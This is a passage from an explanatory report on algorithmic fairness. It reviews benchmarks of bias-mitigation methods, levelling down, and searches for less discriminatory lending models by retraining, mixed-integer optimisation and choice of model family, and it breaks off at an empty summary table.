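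Earlier comparisons often required threshold adjustment to equalise error rates across groups exactly but allowed other methods to leave a gap, which made threshold adjustment look less accurate. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, so that all methods can be compared under the same limit.

The other flaw was that the methods being compared often started from different models. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 79% accurate with a gap of five. Neither is better on both measures. In a step they call "unprocessing", Cruz and Hardt take the fairness-trained model's scores and choose the most accurate threshold for each group, ignoring the gap. If accuracy rises to 79.5%, the ordinary model has the better scores. If it rises to 81%, the fairness-trained model does, and its advantage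 may have nothing to do with how it handles fairness.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the models on 60% of the data and unprocessed all of them on another 20%. They chose the most accurate model, regardless of its disparity, and found its best thresholds for a range of permitted disparities. They then evaluated all the results on the remaining 20%. In every case, adjusting the thresholds of that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of error.

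Part of this result is almost guaranteed. When a method applies a threshold to a score, group thresholds on the same score can reproduce its decisions, so they can hardly do worse on the data used to set them. The experiment also shows that a developer can look for the most accurate scores first and address disparity afterwards. A 2016 theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro predicts this when the scores are close to Bayes-optimal. Other theorists have constructed cases in which this approach fails, but none of these datasets was such a case.

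Gradient-boosting models always had the best scores, and on three of the five census datasets the best-scoring model was trained with a fairness method. Some fairness-trained models also had higher test accuracy than the plain gradient-boosting models. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation, rather than the fairness constraint itself, may explain the improvement, since exponentiated gradient takes about ten times as long to train as a plain model.

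The experiment identifies a method that reaches the fairness–accuracy frontier, but reducing disparity along that frontier still lowers accuracy. The experiment also assumes that the decision-maker may use race, so an employer or lender that can't do so may still need one of the methods that performed worse.

### What later benchmarks confirm and change

Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on five census tasks and one small school dataset. Their results for yes-or-no decisions agree with Cruz and Hardt's. On the health insurance task, they looked for the most accurate classifier that kept each group's selection rate within a set distance of the overall rate, checking groups by sex, age and race separately. With a loose limit of 50%, thresholds reached 78.9% accuracy, and most other methods did as well. Thresholds reached 78.3% with a 30% limit and 77.5% with a 10% limit. Exponentiated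 gradient was the only other method to meet these two stricter limits, with accuracies of 72.3% and about 50% respectively.

Tightening the limit a second time lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.6 points lost the first time, as the theory predicts. Pre-processing methods often couldn't meet strict limits at any strength, which is unsurprising, since removing a pattern from the training data doesn't limit what the finished model does.

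The methods rank differently when the output is a score for a human to consult. Defrance and colleagues measured performance in this setting by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An ordinary model scored 81.2%. One training method that penalises disparity in the scores matched that figure at every limit they tried, while thresholding fell to around 69%, probably because it turns a detailed ranking into a few coarse categories. Although thresholding does best on final decisions, it would be a poor choice for a caseworker who needs the ranking.

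A method's rank can change from one benchmark to another. Exponentiated gradient was among the best of the rival methods in Cruz and Hardt's comparison but among the worst in *ABCFair*. The two studies used different disparity measures and base models, and they tuned the methods differently. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings for each algorithm. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, criticise *ABCFair* for using fixed settings, which can misrepresent how good a method is.

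Tan and colleagues' own benchmark moves from tabular data to images, testing a broad set of training methods on seven datasets that include photographs of faces and skin lesions. They first tune an ordinary model thoroughly. As the baseline, they choose the version closest to an ideal point at which each group gets the best accuracy that any version achieved for it. The baseline has therefore already been selected partly for fairness. They then test whether a mitigation method can narrow the accuracy gap between groups without reducing either group's accuracy below the baseline.

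Most methods didn't reliably beat a well-made ordinary model on images. The exception was data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, such as cropped, rotated or recoloured ones. It often improved both accuracy and parity. The optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and its learning rate also affected both. These results extend to images Cruz and Hardt's finding that a well-made ordinary model is hard to beat, but they don't show that thresholds are the best way to adjust it.

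Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. These models, the largest of which had 109 billion parameters, were more accurate on average than the specially trained classifiers but had similar disparities. Larger model size was only weakly associated with smaller disparities.

### How often mitigation lowers performance

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted outcomes instead of looking for a fairness–accuracy frontier. They tested 17 methods (12 distinct, some in several versions) on eight tasks from five datasets, with seven kinds of model. They ran each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times on different random splits of the data.

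Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations. Averaged over 11 performance measures, performance fell significantly in 53% of them. Disparity fell significantly in only 46%, averaged over four measures, including 59% for selection-rate disparity and 24% for the difference in overall error rates.

These percentages describe what happens when someone applies a method from this collection with mostly standard settings, rather than the probability that a careful developer would have to accept lower accuracy. With fifty runs, even a tiny drop can be statistically significant if it is consistent. Chen and colleagues also report "large" drops, in 42% of cases on average, but they judge size relative to the variation between runs. If accuracy varies by 0.3 points from one split to the next, a drop of 0.24 points counts as large. Every combination also has equal weight, so adding more poor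 methods would raise the percentage.

Chen and colleagues judged the trade-offs against a deliberately naive baseline called Fairea, which replaces a random share of the original model's decisions with the most common outcome in the data. As that share rises, accuracy and the disparity between groups both fall, because more people get the same decision. A worthwhile method should lose less accuracy than this baseline for the same reduction in disparity.

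Mitigation worsened both disparity and accuracy (or another overall performance measure) in 25% of runs. Reweighting did best by this test. It improved both in 27% of runs and beat the baseline's trade-off in another 50%, but worsened both in 12%. One post-processing method worsened both in 68%.

Results depended heavily on whether the evaluation used the disparity measure that the method was built to reduce. Reject option classification changes only uncertain decisions, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. Chen and colleagues tuned it to reduce differences in selection rates. It then worsened both accuracy and disparity in 1.3% of runs when disparity was measured by selection rates, and in 22.6% when it was measured by error rates.

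No method was best in every case. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but the equalised-odds post-processor in this study is weaker than theirs. It starts from yes-or-no decisions and changes some of them at random, so it can't target the borderline cases, where changes reduce accuracy least. The datasets are also far smaller, and the models used standard settings.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examines which groups gain and lose from bias mitigation. On tabular data, methods typically raised selection rates and recall for the disadvantaged group and lowered them for the advantaged one. Depending on the method, recall rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. The paper calls this a zero-sum trade-off. These results don't update the earlier 66% figure, because a group's recall can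 fall while overall accuracy stays the same.

### Comparing classifiers at equal selection rates

A classifier that selects very few people will have a small selection-rate gap even if its ranking is heavily biased. Suppose two models each rank 100 men and 100 women. Model X selects ten men and two women, a gap of eight percentage points. Model Y selects 50 men and 40 women, a gap of ten points. Y's gap is larger, but it could be smaller than X's if both models selected the same number of people. If Y selected only 12 people, they might be seven men and five women, a gap of two points, compared with X's eight. If X selected 90, they might be 60 men and 30 women, a gap of 30 points, compared with Y's ten.

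Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, argues that comparisons which ignore this can reach the wrong conclusion. The proposed correction divides the gap by the largest one possible at the same selection rate, which occurs when the classifier selects everyone in the favoured group before anyone else. If the favoured group is a share α of the population and the classifier selects a share π, then:

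$$\text{largest gap} = \min\left(\frac{\pi}{\alpha},\ \frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Žliobaitė applied the correction to classifiers trained on the Adult census income dataset. Some were trained on "massaged" data, a pre-processing method in which the developer relabels some low-ranked men from positive to negative, and the same number of high-ranked women from negative to positive, until the two groups have equal base rates. About 67.5% of the people in the dataset are men, so a classifier that selects 15.4% of everyone can select at most 22.8% of the men, which happens when it selects no women.

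| Classifier | Selection rate | Gap between men and women | Largest possible gap (approx.) | Gap as share of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, massaged data | 15.4% | 6.8 points | 23 points | 29.7% |
| Logistic regression, massaged data | 22.1% | 6.9 points | 33 points | 21.3% |
| Naive Bayes, original data, using sex | 15.4% | 13.5 points | 23 points | 59.7% |
| Logistic regression, original data, without sex | 20.1% | 17.6 points | 30 points | 59.6% |

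The first classifier is marginally fairer than the second by the raw gap, but clearly less fair after the correction. The correction also removes the entire four-point difference in the last two rows, which arose because naive Bayes (a simple probability model) selected fewer people.

Accuracy has the same problem. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so a classifier that rejects everyone is about 75% accurate. Žliobaitė therefore recommends Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier improves on random decisions made at the same selection rate:

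$$\kappa = \frac{A - R}{1 - R}$$

A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the accuracy of the random decisions. The second classifier in the table is 83.5% accurate, and random decisions at its selection rate would be right 64% of the time, so its kappa is 0.54.

The correction is suitable for comparing rankings. If an organisation will select 15.4% of applicants, however, applicants will experience the raw gap, and the simplest solution is to test every candidate model at that selection rate. A programme with a fixed number of places has to do this anyway.

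The large comparisons don't hold the selection rate constant, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter. When mitigation raised recall among people with good outcomes, it usually lowered the share of people with bad outcomes whom the classifier correctly rejected. The correlation between the two changes was −0.89, and it was negative in all 56 pairings of task and model. This would happen if many methods mainly made classifiers accept more or fewer people. Moving a single threshold shared by all groups might therefore produce some of the gains and losses attributed to mitigation.

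### Levelling down

A model can also narrow the gap between groups by getting worse for both. If its recall is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, replacing half of its decisions with coin flips lowers recall to 70% in A and 65% in B. This halves the gap but leaves nobody better off. Reporting only overall accuracy and the size of the gap would make this look like an ordinary trade-off.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing fairness methods for image classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as eyeglasses. The methods resample the data, penalise disparity or try to remove information about sex. The paper compared accuracy for people labelled male and everyone else. On average over 13 attributes, every method lowered accuracy for both the worse-off and the better-off group.

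Their explanation starts by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), error because the model can't fit the pattern (B, for bias), and error because the model has learned details of its particular training set that don't carry over to new cases (V, for variance). The gap between the groups is then:

$$\text{gap} = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) - (N_B + B_B + V_B)|$$

For a simple model on tabular data, noise and bias make up most of the error. Both are visible in the training data, so balancing the groups' training errors tends to balance their errors on new people. A large image model can fit its training images almost perfectly, so both groups have close to zero training error and the model already satisfies a fairness constraint applied to the training data. The remaining gap is the difference in variance, V_A − V_B, which appears only on new images. A method that never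 uses held-out data can't target this gap, but it can still shrink it by making the model worse for everyone.

If this explanation is right, better generalisation should help the worse-off group. Zietlow and colleagues tested this with a method that blends similar face images to generate new ones, concentrating on whichever group is doing worst on held-out data. The table gives averages over 32 attributes. In the second setting, the researchers also divided people by whether they truly had the attribute, making four groups.

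| Setting | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in worst-off group | Recall gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 images: ordinary model | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two groups, 10,000 images: with new images | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 images: ordinary model | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 images: with new images | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

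With two groups, the new images slightly improved accuracy both overall and for the worst-off group, but they widened the recall gap. A developer who chose the model with the smaller recall gap would have rejected the more accurate one. With four groups there was a trade-off, as overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points while accuracy in the worst-off group rose by 6.3 points.

Simpler augmentation also worked in a separate test, where a standard set of random image changes raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%. Adding the generated images raised it to 90.3%. This fits Tan and colleagues' later finding that augmentation is the most dependable option for images.

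Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make a moral argument about the problem. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can reclassify uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more unnecessary scans. A gap remains when the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable. The developers could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but this would leave more white patients with undetected cancer and would not benefit any Black patient.

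Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that standard fairness measures encourage this last step because they record only the difference between groups. The most accurate way to close a gap is to move both groups' thresholds. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with a slightly more flexible model and found that it closed gaps partly by raising rates for one group and partly by lowering them for the other. They object that lowering rates harms people arbitrarily, shows a lack of equal concern for them, and fails the aims of equality law, which are to improve the position of disadvantaged groups.

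Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. A hospital might require recall of at least 85% for both Black and white patients, and then maximise accuracy. In the earlier lending example, this "levelling up" lost twice as much accuracy as moving both thresholds.

One reply is that the term covers both redistribution between groups and harm to both groups. In the Fairlearn test, the disadvantaged group gained, as it usually did in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. That is redistribution, even if the advantaged group lost more than necessary. Zietlow and colleagues' image classifiers made both groups worse off, which is much harder to defend. The evidence of both groups losing comes mainly from images, so we can't assume it applies to a typical credit model.

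Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that aren't needed to help anyone, so their objection is also weaker when places are scarce. If a clinic can scan only 1,000 people, it can raise the disadvantaged group's selection rate only by lowering the advantaged group's. The objection is strongest where capacity can expand, as with a diagnosis.

Levelling up can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because some of the extra borrowers approved in B will default, which can harm them as well as the lender. A minimum recall rate does not limit the number of such loans.

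Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reject the levelling-down objection because they think equality can make an outcome better in one respect even if it benefits nobody. They can still oppose levelling down cancer screening, because the loss of health can easily outweigh the gain in equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justifiable, but argue that developers rarely collect the evidence needed to justify it. At a minimum, developers can report each group's rates before and after mitigation to show which groups gained or lost.

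### The datasets behind the comparisons

Researchers reuse a few convenient datasets. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three. One of the five in their study, German Credit, has 1,000 people and dates from 1973 to 1975. Cruz and Hardt refused to use it, partly because errors in its coding make it impossible to recover each person's sex. They also left out COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, because of problems with how its compilers measured and gathered the data. Developers have tuned many methods on these datasets, so good results on them may partly reflect that tuning.

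Larger datasets solve the problem of small samples, but they can have too little disparity to show which methods reduce it best. When Cruz and Hardt restricted the census data to Black and White people, the most accurate model on two of the five tasks already had a gap below one percentage point.

The targets are often arbitrary too, and don't match decisions that institutions make. The target in Adult is whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and the CelebA target in Tan and colleagues' benchmark is whether a person has wavy hair. The choice of target determines the base rates and the number of borderline cases, which both affect how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the gap between groups. A one-point loss of accuracy on Adult is therefore poor evidence about the loss at a particular bank.

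The datasets also don't record what a percentage point of accuracy is worth to a particular hospital or lender. Chen and colleagues wanted to include deployed systems, but the organisations that run them rarely release their code or data, for legal and privacy reasons.

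## Experiments that retrain models and pick the least disparate one

The methods in those comparisons change the data, the training procedure or the thresholds to narrow a gap. A developer can also keep an ordinary training procedure, run it many times and choose the model with the smallest gap. Models produced this way don't use group membership to make decisions, so lenders and employers that can't set group-specific thresholds may be able to use this approach. The developer needs to know people's groups only when comparing the finished models.

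### How the search works

A lender could run the search in five steps:

1. Split its past cases into training, evaluation and test data.
2. Train 100 models on the training data with the same features and settings, varying only something arbitrary.
3. Measure every model's disparity on the evaluation data.
4. Pick the model with the smallest disparity, perhaps after ruling out any that are too inaccurate.
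5. Measure the chosen model's disparity and utility on the test data.

The lender can vary the random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices a training program makes. In a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, the seed determines which applicants and features go into each tree. Logistic regression normally involves no such choices, so the lender has to vary the data instead. It can draw applicants at random from the training data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some applicants appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all, so each sample produces a slightly different model.

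The last step guards against the winner's curse.

### Results on Adult and German Credit

Laufer and colleagues ran this search on the Adult income data and on German Credit, measuring the gap in selection rates between men and women. Their simple models used four features for the 32,561 people in Adult and five for the 1,000 in German Credit. For each kind of model and each source of variation, they trained 10,000 models. They then drew 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap on the evaluation data, and compared its test results with the average of the 100. They repeated this procedure 2,000 times.

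| Dataset and model | What varied | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility | How often the pick had the smallest test disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Sample | −4.53* | −0.0110 | 73.1% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Sample | −1.70* | −0.0189* | 63.9% |
| Adult, random forest | Seed | −0.58* | +0.0130* | 29.8% |
| Adult, random forest | Sample | −0.96* | +0.0119* | 37.4% |
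| German Credit, decision tree | Sample | −0.19 | −0.0008 | 1.05% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | Sample | −1.36 | −0.0061 | 1.75% |
| German Credit, random forest | Seed | +0.15 | −0.0032 | 0.40% |
| German Credit, random forest | Sample | −0.61 | +0.0034 | 1.25% |

Utility is again TPR − λ·FPR. An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95% of the 2,000 draws.

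On the Adult dataset, disparity fell for every kind of model. Utility rose for random forests, so the chosen forest was better than the average forest on both measures. For logistic regression, utility fell, which is an ordinary trade-off. The procedure can lower utility because the developer picks the model on disparity alone.

Random forests had the largest initial gaps but gained the least from the search, probably because they are stable. A single decision tree can change shape when a few cases change, whereas a forest averages over many trees, which smooths out most of these differences. A larger initial gap leaves more room for reduction, but the search can only reduce it if the models it produces differ from one another.

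The last column compares the search with guessing. A developer who picked one of the 100 models at random would have a 1% chance of finding the one with the smallest test disparity. On Adult, the search found that model in 30% to 73% of draws, so the evaluation data helped a lot in identifying it. On German Credit, the search's success rate was close to chance.

Even on Adult, a firm choosing among random forests would usually reject at least one model that later turned out to have a smaller gap. Some legal scholars have suggested penalising firms that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues argue against this, because a firm that searches in good faith will often reject such a model too.

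They attribute the German Credit result to the small sample and the tiny starting disparity. If the test data contained 100 men and 100 women, a single decision would change the gap by one percentage point, and most of the changes in the table are smaller than that. The dataset also has errors in how it records sex, which helped persuade Cruz and Hardt to reject it.

Laufer and colleagues split each dataset once, and all 2,000 draws reuse the same 10,000 models and test cases. The intervals and asterisks therefore reflect how much the result depends on which 100 models the developer happened to train, but not how much it would change with a different sample of people. If a fifth of Adult served as test data, a reduction of 0.58 points would mean different decisions for roughly a dozen women. The random forest results could plausibly disappear with another split, but the decision tree result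 seems too large for that.

### How much retrained models differ

Hays and colleagues avoided the problem of a small test sample by treating an entire dataset as the population. They drew 3,000 people from it and trained 5,000 models on random parts of that sample. They then calculated each model's disparity and accuracy across the full dataset, so they knew the true figures, which a real developer never does.

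They did this for Adult, for a census task of predicting who is employed in Alabama, and for New York mortgage applications from 2017. They measured disparity as the gap in selection rates between White people and everyone else. They repeated the process with 45 samples to reduce the influence of any one. The table gives the average disparity in percentage points, its standard deviation in brackets, and the average accuracy.

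| Model | Adult | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0), 82.4% | 7.3 (1.5), 78.0% | 30.0 (2.1), 73.4% |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3), 81.8% | 3.2 (1.4), 81.0% | 19.2 (5.2), 74.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 10.9 (1.3), 82.1% | 6.3 (1.3), 80.8% | 19.4 (1.3), 78.0% |

Hays and colleagues report that disparity often varied by about 20 points across models, while accuracy varied by less than five points in almost every setting. They conclude that picking the least disparate model would usually reduce accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where the least disparate model might be about five points less accurate.

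The 20-point range exaggerates what a firm could gain. It is the distance between the extremes of a very large number of models, and it pools models from all 45 samples. A firm has only one sample, so it can't choose models found with the others.

The standard deviations are a better guide. Suppose the disparities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, as for logistic regression on Adult, and the firm can measure them perfectly. On average, the least disparate of 10 models will be 1.5 points below the mean, the least disparate of 100 will be 2.5 points below it, and the least disparate of 1,000 will be 3.2 points below it. The last 900 models lower the disparity by only 0.7 points because each new model is less likely to improve on the lowest disparity so far.

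The experiments followed the same pattern. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several settings the gains were already very small after fewer than ten. Hays and colleagues estimate that training all of their roughly four million models would cost about $165 on rented computers, so a search of 60 models would be little financial burden for a firm with data of this size.

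They also repeated the experiment with Fairlearn, the toolkit discussed earlier, set to allow a gap of up to 20 points. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the average gap fell from 30.0 to 24.1 points and accuracy from 73.4% to 73.3%. The average gap was still above the limit, presumably because Fairlearn enforces the limit on the training data. The gap also varied more between models, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points instead of 2.1, so choosing among them could still reduce it.

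### Deciding when to stop

A claimant can always say that the firm should have trained one more model. Hays and colleagues offer a rule for answering this objection. The expected gain from another model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. That improvement can't exceed the best model's current disparity, because the gap can't fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least two, this gives:

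$$\text{expected gain} \le u_t \left[1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]$$

Here u_t is the smallest disparity found so far, and δ is the risk of error the firm accepts, such as 5%. The expression in square brackets is a cautious upper limit on the chance of finding a better model.

Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 points. After 100 models, the expression in brackets is 7.4%, so another model would reduce the gap by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is 0.10 points. The firm stops when the limit falls below the cost of training a model divided by what a one-point reduction is worth to the firm. If a model costs $1 to train and a one-point reduction is worth $10, the firm can stop when the limit reaches 0.1 points, just before the thousandth model.

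The limit is cautious because it has to hold however long the firm searches. On average, the chance that the next model beats the best of 100 is about 1%, compared with the limit of 7.4%. In the experiments, following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary, and the excess was larger for logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

A court could also apply the rule in reverse. It could use the point at which a firm stopped training to estimate how costly the firm must have considered further training, relative to the benefit of a smaller gap, and then ask whether that judgment was reasonable.

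The rule's guarantee is less reliable when the firm can only estimate disparity. With a 5% risk of error, the limit should fail in at most 5% of searches. For the ordinary models, it never failed on the mortgage data, but it failed in 0.6% to 7.7% of searches on Adult and 16% to 38% on the employment data. These rates cover only the first 100 models of each search, so longer searches could fail more often.

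The guarantee assumes that measured disparity understates the winning model's true disparity by at least as much later in the search as earlier. The paper states this in words, but its printed inequality is reversed, and the proof doesn't work with that version. Hays and colleagues blame the failures on their artificial set-up, which they say violates the assumption in a way that real data probably wouldn't. They may be right, but their check for violations uses the reversed inequality, so it doesn't confirm their explanation. A firm that wants to rely on the rule in court should test it on its own data first.

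Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only one way of producing models. A firm that can gain nothing more by changing the random seed may still find a better model by changing the features, the model family or the outcome the model predicts.

### Why more training data should narrow the choice

Retrained models differ partly because each learns from a limited sample. With more data, the peculiarities of individual cases affect the models less, so the models become more alike.

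For a simple model such as logistic regression, the differences caused by sampling shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size. With 300,000 cases instead of 3,000, they would be about a tenth as large. In the bell-curve example, the best of 100 models would be 0.25 points below the average instead of 2.5. Models that depend heavily on the random seed, such as neural networks, may not follow this rule, because training can produce different models even on the same large dataset.

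Hays and colleagues expect lenders to gain less from retraining than the paper's experiments suggest, because lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of past cases. Training also takes longer on larger datasets, which is another reason to stop retraining sooner.

More evaluation data helps the search by making real differences between models easier to detect. A large lender can therefore identify its least disparate model more reliably than a small lender can, but it has less to gain because its models vary less.

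An outside auditor may lack both the firm's data and its computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes scaling laws for this situation. These formulas extrapolate from small models that an auditor can train to the trade-off that a larger model would face.

### Searching every linear model

Retraining explores only the models that an ordinary training procedure produces. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search all linear classifiers instead. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. Their method finds the weights that minimise the recall gap between two groups without raising the overall false negative rate (the share of good borrowers refused) or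 the false positive rate.

They write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each applicant has a variable that is 1 if the classifier makes a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. A solver then searches the possible weights, ruling out whole regions that can't contain a better answer. It reports the best model found and a lower limit on the disparity of any linear model. If that model's disparity equals the limit, no better linear model exists for that set of people, which random retraining can never show.

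They tried it on three datasets: FICO home-equity loan applications, German Credit and Adult. For FICO, the groups were people with long and short credit histories, since lenders use a short history as a proxy in fairness audits. For the other two, the groups were men and women. They trained an existing model on 60% of each dataset, searched for an alternative on another 20% (the audit data) and tested both models on the remaining 20%. They used two kinds of existing model and three sets of lending conditions for each dataset, which made 18 searches. The solver completed 14 within the one-hour limit.

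It found a less disparate model in all 18 cases on the audit data, and the gap was smaller in 15 of them on the test data. The table shows the results when the existing model was a logistic regression and lending conditions were unchanged.

| | FICO | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the audit data (approx.) | 2,100 | 200 | 6,500 |
| Recall gap on audit data, old and new model | 13.9, 3.3 points | 12.3, 0.0 points | 0.9, 0.0 points |
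| Recall gap on test data, old and new model | 10.2, 2.3 points | 6.9, 4.7 points | 4.7, 4.3 points |
| False negative rate on test data, old and new model | 51.2%, 52.1% | 42.4%, 20.9% | 84.1%, 82.8% |
| False positive rate on test data, old and new model | 11.6%, 12.6% | 34.4%, 62.3% | 1.2%, 1.1% |

On German Credit, the new model had no recall gap on the audit data because it approved every good borrower. It could do this with a lower false positive rate than the old model because it had 56 features to fit to only 200 people. A lender would not consider the two models equivalent, because on the test data the new one refused 21% of good borrowers and approved 62% of bad ones, while the old one approved 34% of bad ones.

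The FICO results are more encouraging. Most of the reduction held for new people. The gap fell by almost eight points, while each error rate rose by about one point. Many organisations might accept that trade-off.

Gillis and colleagues say that the gains generalised in 15 of 18 cases, which is correct for disparity alone. If the new model's error rates on the test data must also be no higher than the old one's, only two cases qualify to the precision reported, both on Adult. Allowing the half-point tolerance they used in searches against random forests adds a third. Some of the other failures are small, and a one-point difference could be noise. Even so, the results are much stronger evidence that lenders can reduce disparity with a small increase in error than that they can do so with no increase.

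The starting disparity was also hard to measure. The old model's gap on German Credit was 12.3 points in one set of 200 people and 6.9 in another. On Adult, it was 0.9 points in the audit data and 4.7 in the test data. An auditor looking only at the audit data would have concluded that the model had almost no gap on Adult.

### The set of nearly optimal models

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, ask what a developer could achieve with complete freedom over decisions. They treat every possible assignment of yes or no decisions to a given set of people as a model. They then study the Rashomon set, the models whose expected accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best possible.

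The direct search estimates each person's probability of a positive outcome and then, in effect, adjusts group-specific thresholds until the selection-rate gap closes or accuracy has fallen by the maximum allowed. It is therefore subject to the same legal limits as group-specific thresholds.

Closing the selection-rate gap reduced expected accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and on Heritage Health, a dataset of 184,308 people, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. The squared-gap rule would predict these differences for gaps of different sizes.

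Dai and colleagues compared the models found by this search with models drawn at random from the same set. The random models were much more disparate at every level of accuracy. On German Credit, with an allowance of two percentage points, a developer who drew 40 random models and kept the least disparate could expect to cut the gap by about 46%. The search removed the whole gap using less than a quarter of that allowance.

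Random models also tend to lose accuracy without any gain in fairness. Dai and colleagues prove that, as the number of people grows, the average model in the set loses almost as much accuracy as the developer allows. There are far more ways to make many poor decisions than a few, so most models in the set are close to the lowest accuracy allowed.

Random drawing was particularly ineffective on Heritage Health. When a randomly drawn model changes thousands of decisions almost independently, the changes largely cancel out within each group and the gap barely changes. Drawing from ordinary logistic regression models worked better there, probably because changing one weight shifts predictions for many similar people in the same direction. This suggests that random draws from the whole set of models are a poor guide to how much retraining can reduce the gap.

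The choice between models affects many people even when accuracy hardly changes. When models were allowed to be up to two points less accurate than the most accurate one, the average random model differed from it in 12% of decisions on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on Heritage Health. The direct search spread its changes less evenly between groups. To close the gap on German Credit, it changed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, mainly because women are the smaller group.

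Ordinary training may be unable to produce many of these models. The estimates of lost accuracy also depend on the estimated probabilities being correct. Dai and colleagues got similar results when they estimated the probabilities with a different kind of model, but both kinds could share the same errors. Their results show that a small loss of accuracy can close many gaps if a developer can target borderline cases by group.

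### Choosing a different kind of model

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a search should begin by comparing model families, because this takes less computing power and expertise than exploring one family in depth. Most of the researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation. They compared five families of models trained to predict whether US mortgage applications from 2021 were approved or denied.

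The table shows the size of the gap between the rates at which the model denied White and Black applicants. The left column covers applicants whom lenders had denied, and the right column covers those whom lenders had approved.

| Model | Gap among denied applicants | Gap among approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 points | 10 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 points | 4 points |
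| Decision tree | 11 points | 17 points |
| Naive Bayes | 14 points | 5 points |
| Random forest | 24 points | 43 points |

Random forests were the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%, but had by far the largest gaps. Logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which classifies each applicant from the most similar past cases, were fairly accurate and had much smaller gaps. A lender might reasonably give up a little accuracy to use either.

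Samad and colleagues measure accuracy as agreement with past lending decisions, not success in predicting repayment. They assume that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. They also simulate a lender with $1 billion to lend and find that random forests without race as a feature produce the highest expected loan value, but with a higher denial rate for Black applicants. Because they set the probability of repayment equal to the model's accuracy, the simulation largely restates the accuracy comparison in dollars.

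The model families rank differently in other experiments. Laufer and colleagues also found that random forests had both the highest utility and the largest gaps, but Hays and colleagues found that they had the smallest average gap on all three datasets. The studies use different features, settings and groups. Laufer and colleagues also gave the two outcomes equal weight in training, which would increase selection rates on Adult and could widen the gap. A developer can't assume that random forests are generally more or less disparate than other models.

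In some cases, changing the model family helped far more than retraining. On the mortgage data used by Hays and colleagues, gradient boosting was 4.6 points more accurate than logistic regression, and its disparity was 10.6 points lower. On the employment data, random forests were 3.0 points more accurate than logistic regression, and their disparity was 4.1 points lower. These are the clearest joint improvements in any of these experiments. They are averages over many models, measured on the full population, so lucky selection of a single model can't explain them.

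They are also improvements on a fairly weak starting point, so a lender already using well-tuned gradient boosting couldn't make the same gain. On Adult, moving from logistic regression to random forests narrowed the gap by 3.8 points but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, so even a lender starting with logistic regression would sometimes face a trade-off.

### Starting disparity, model family and data size

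| Factor | What the experiments found | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
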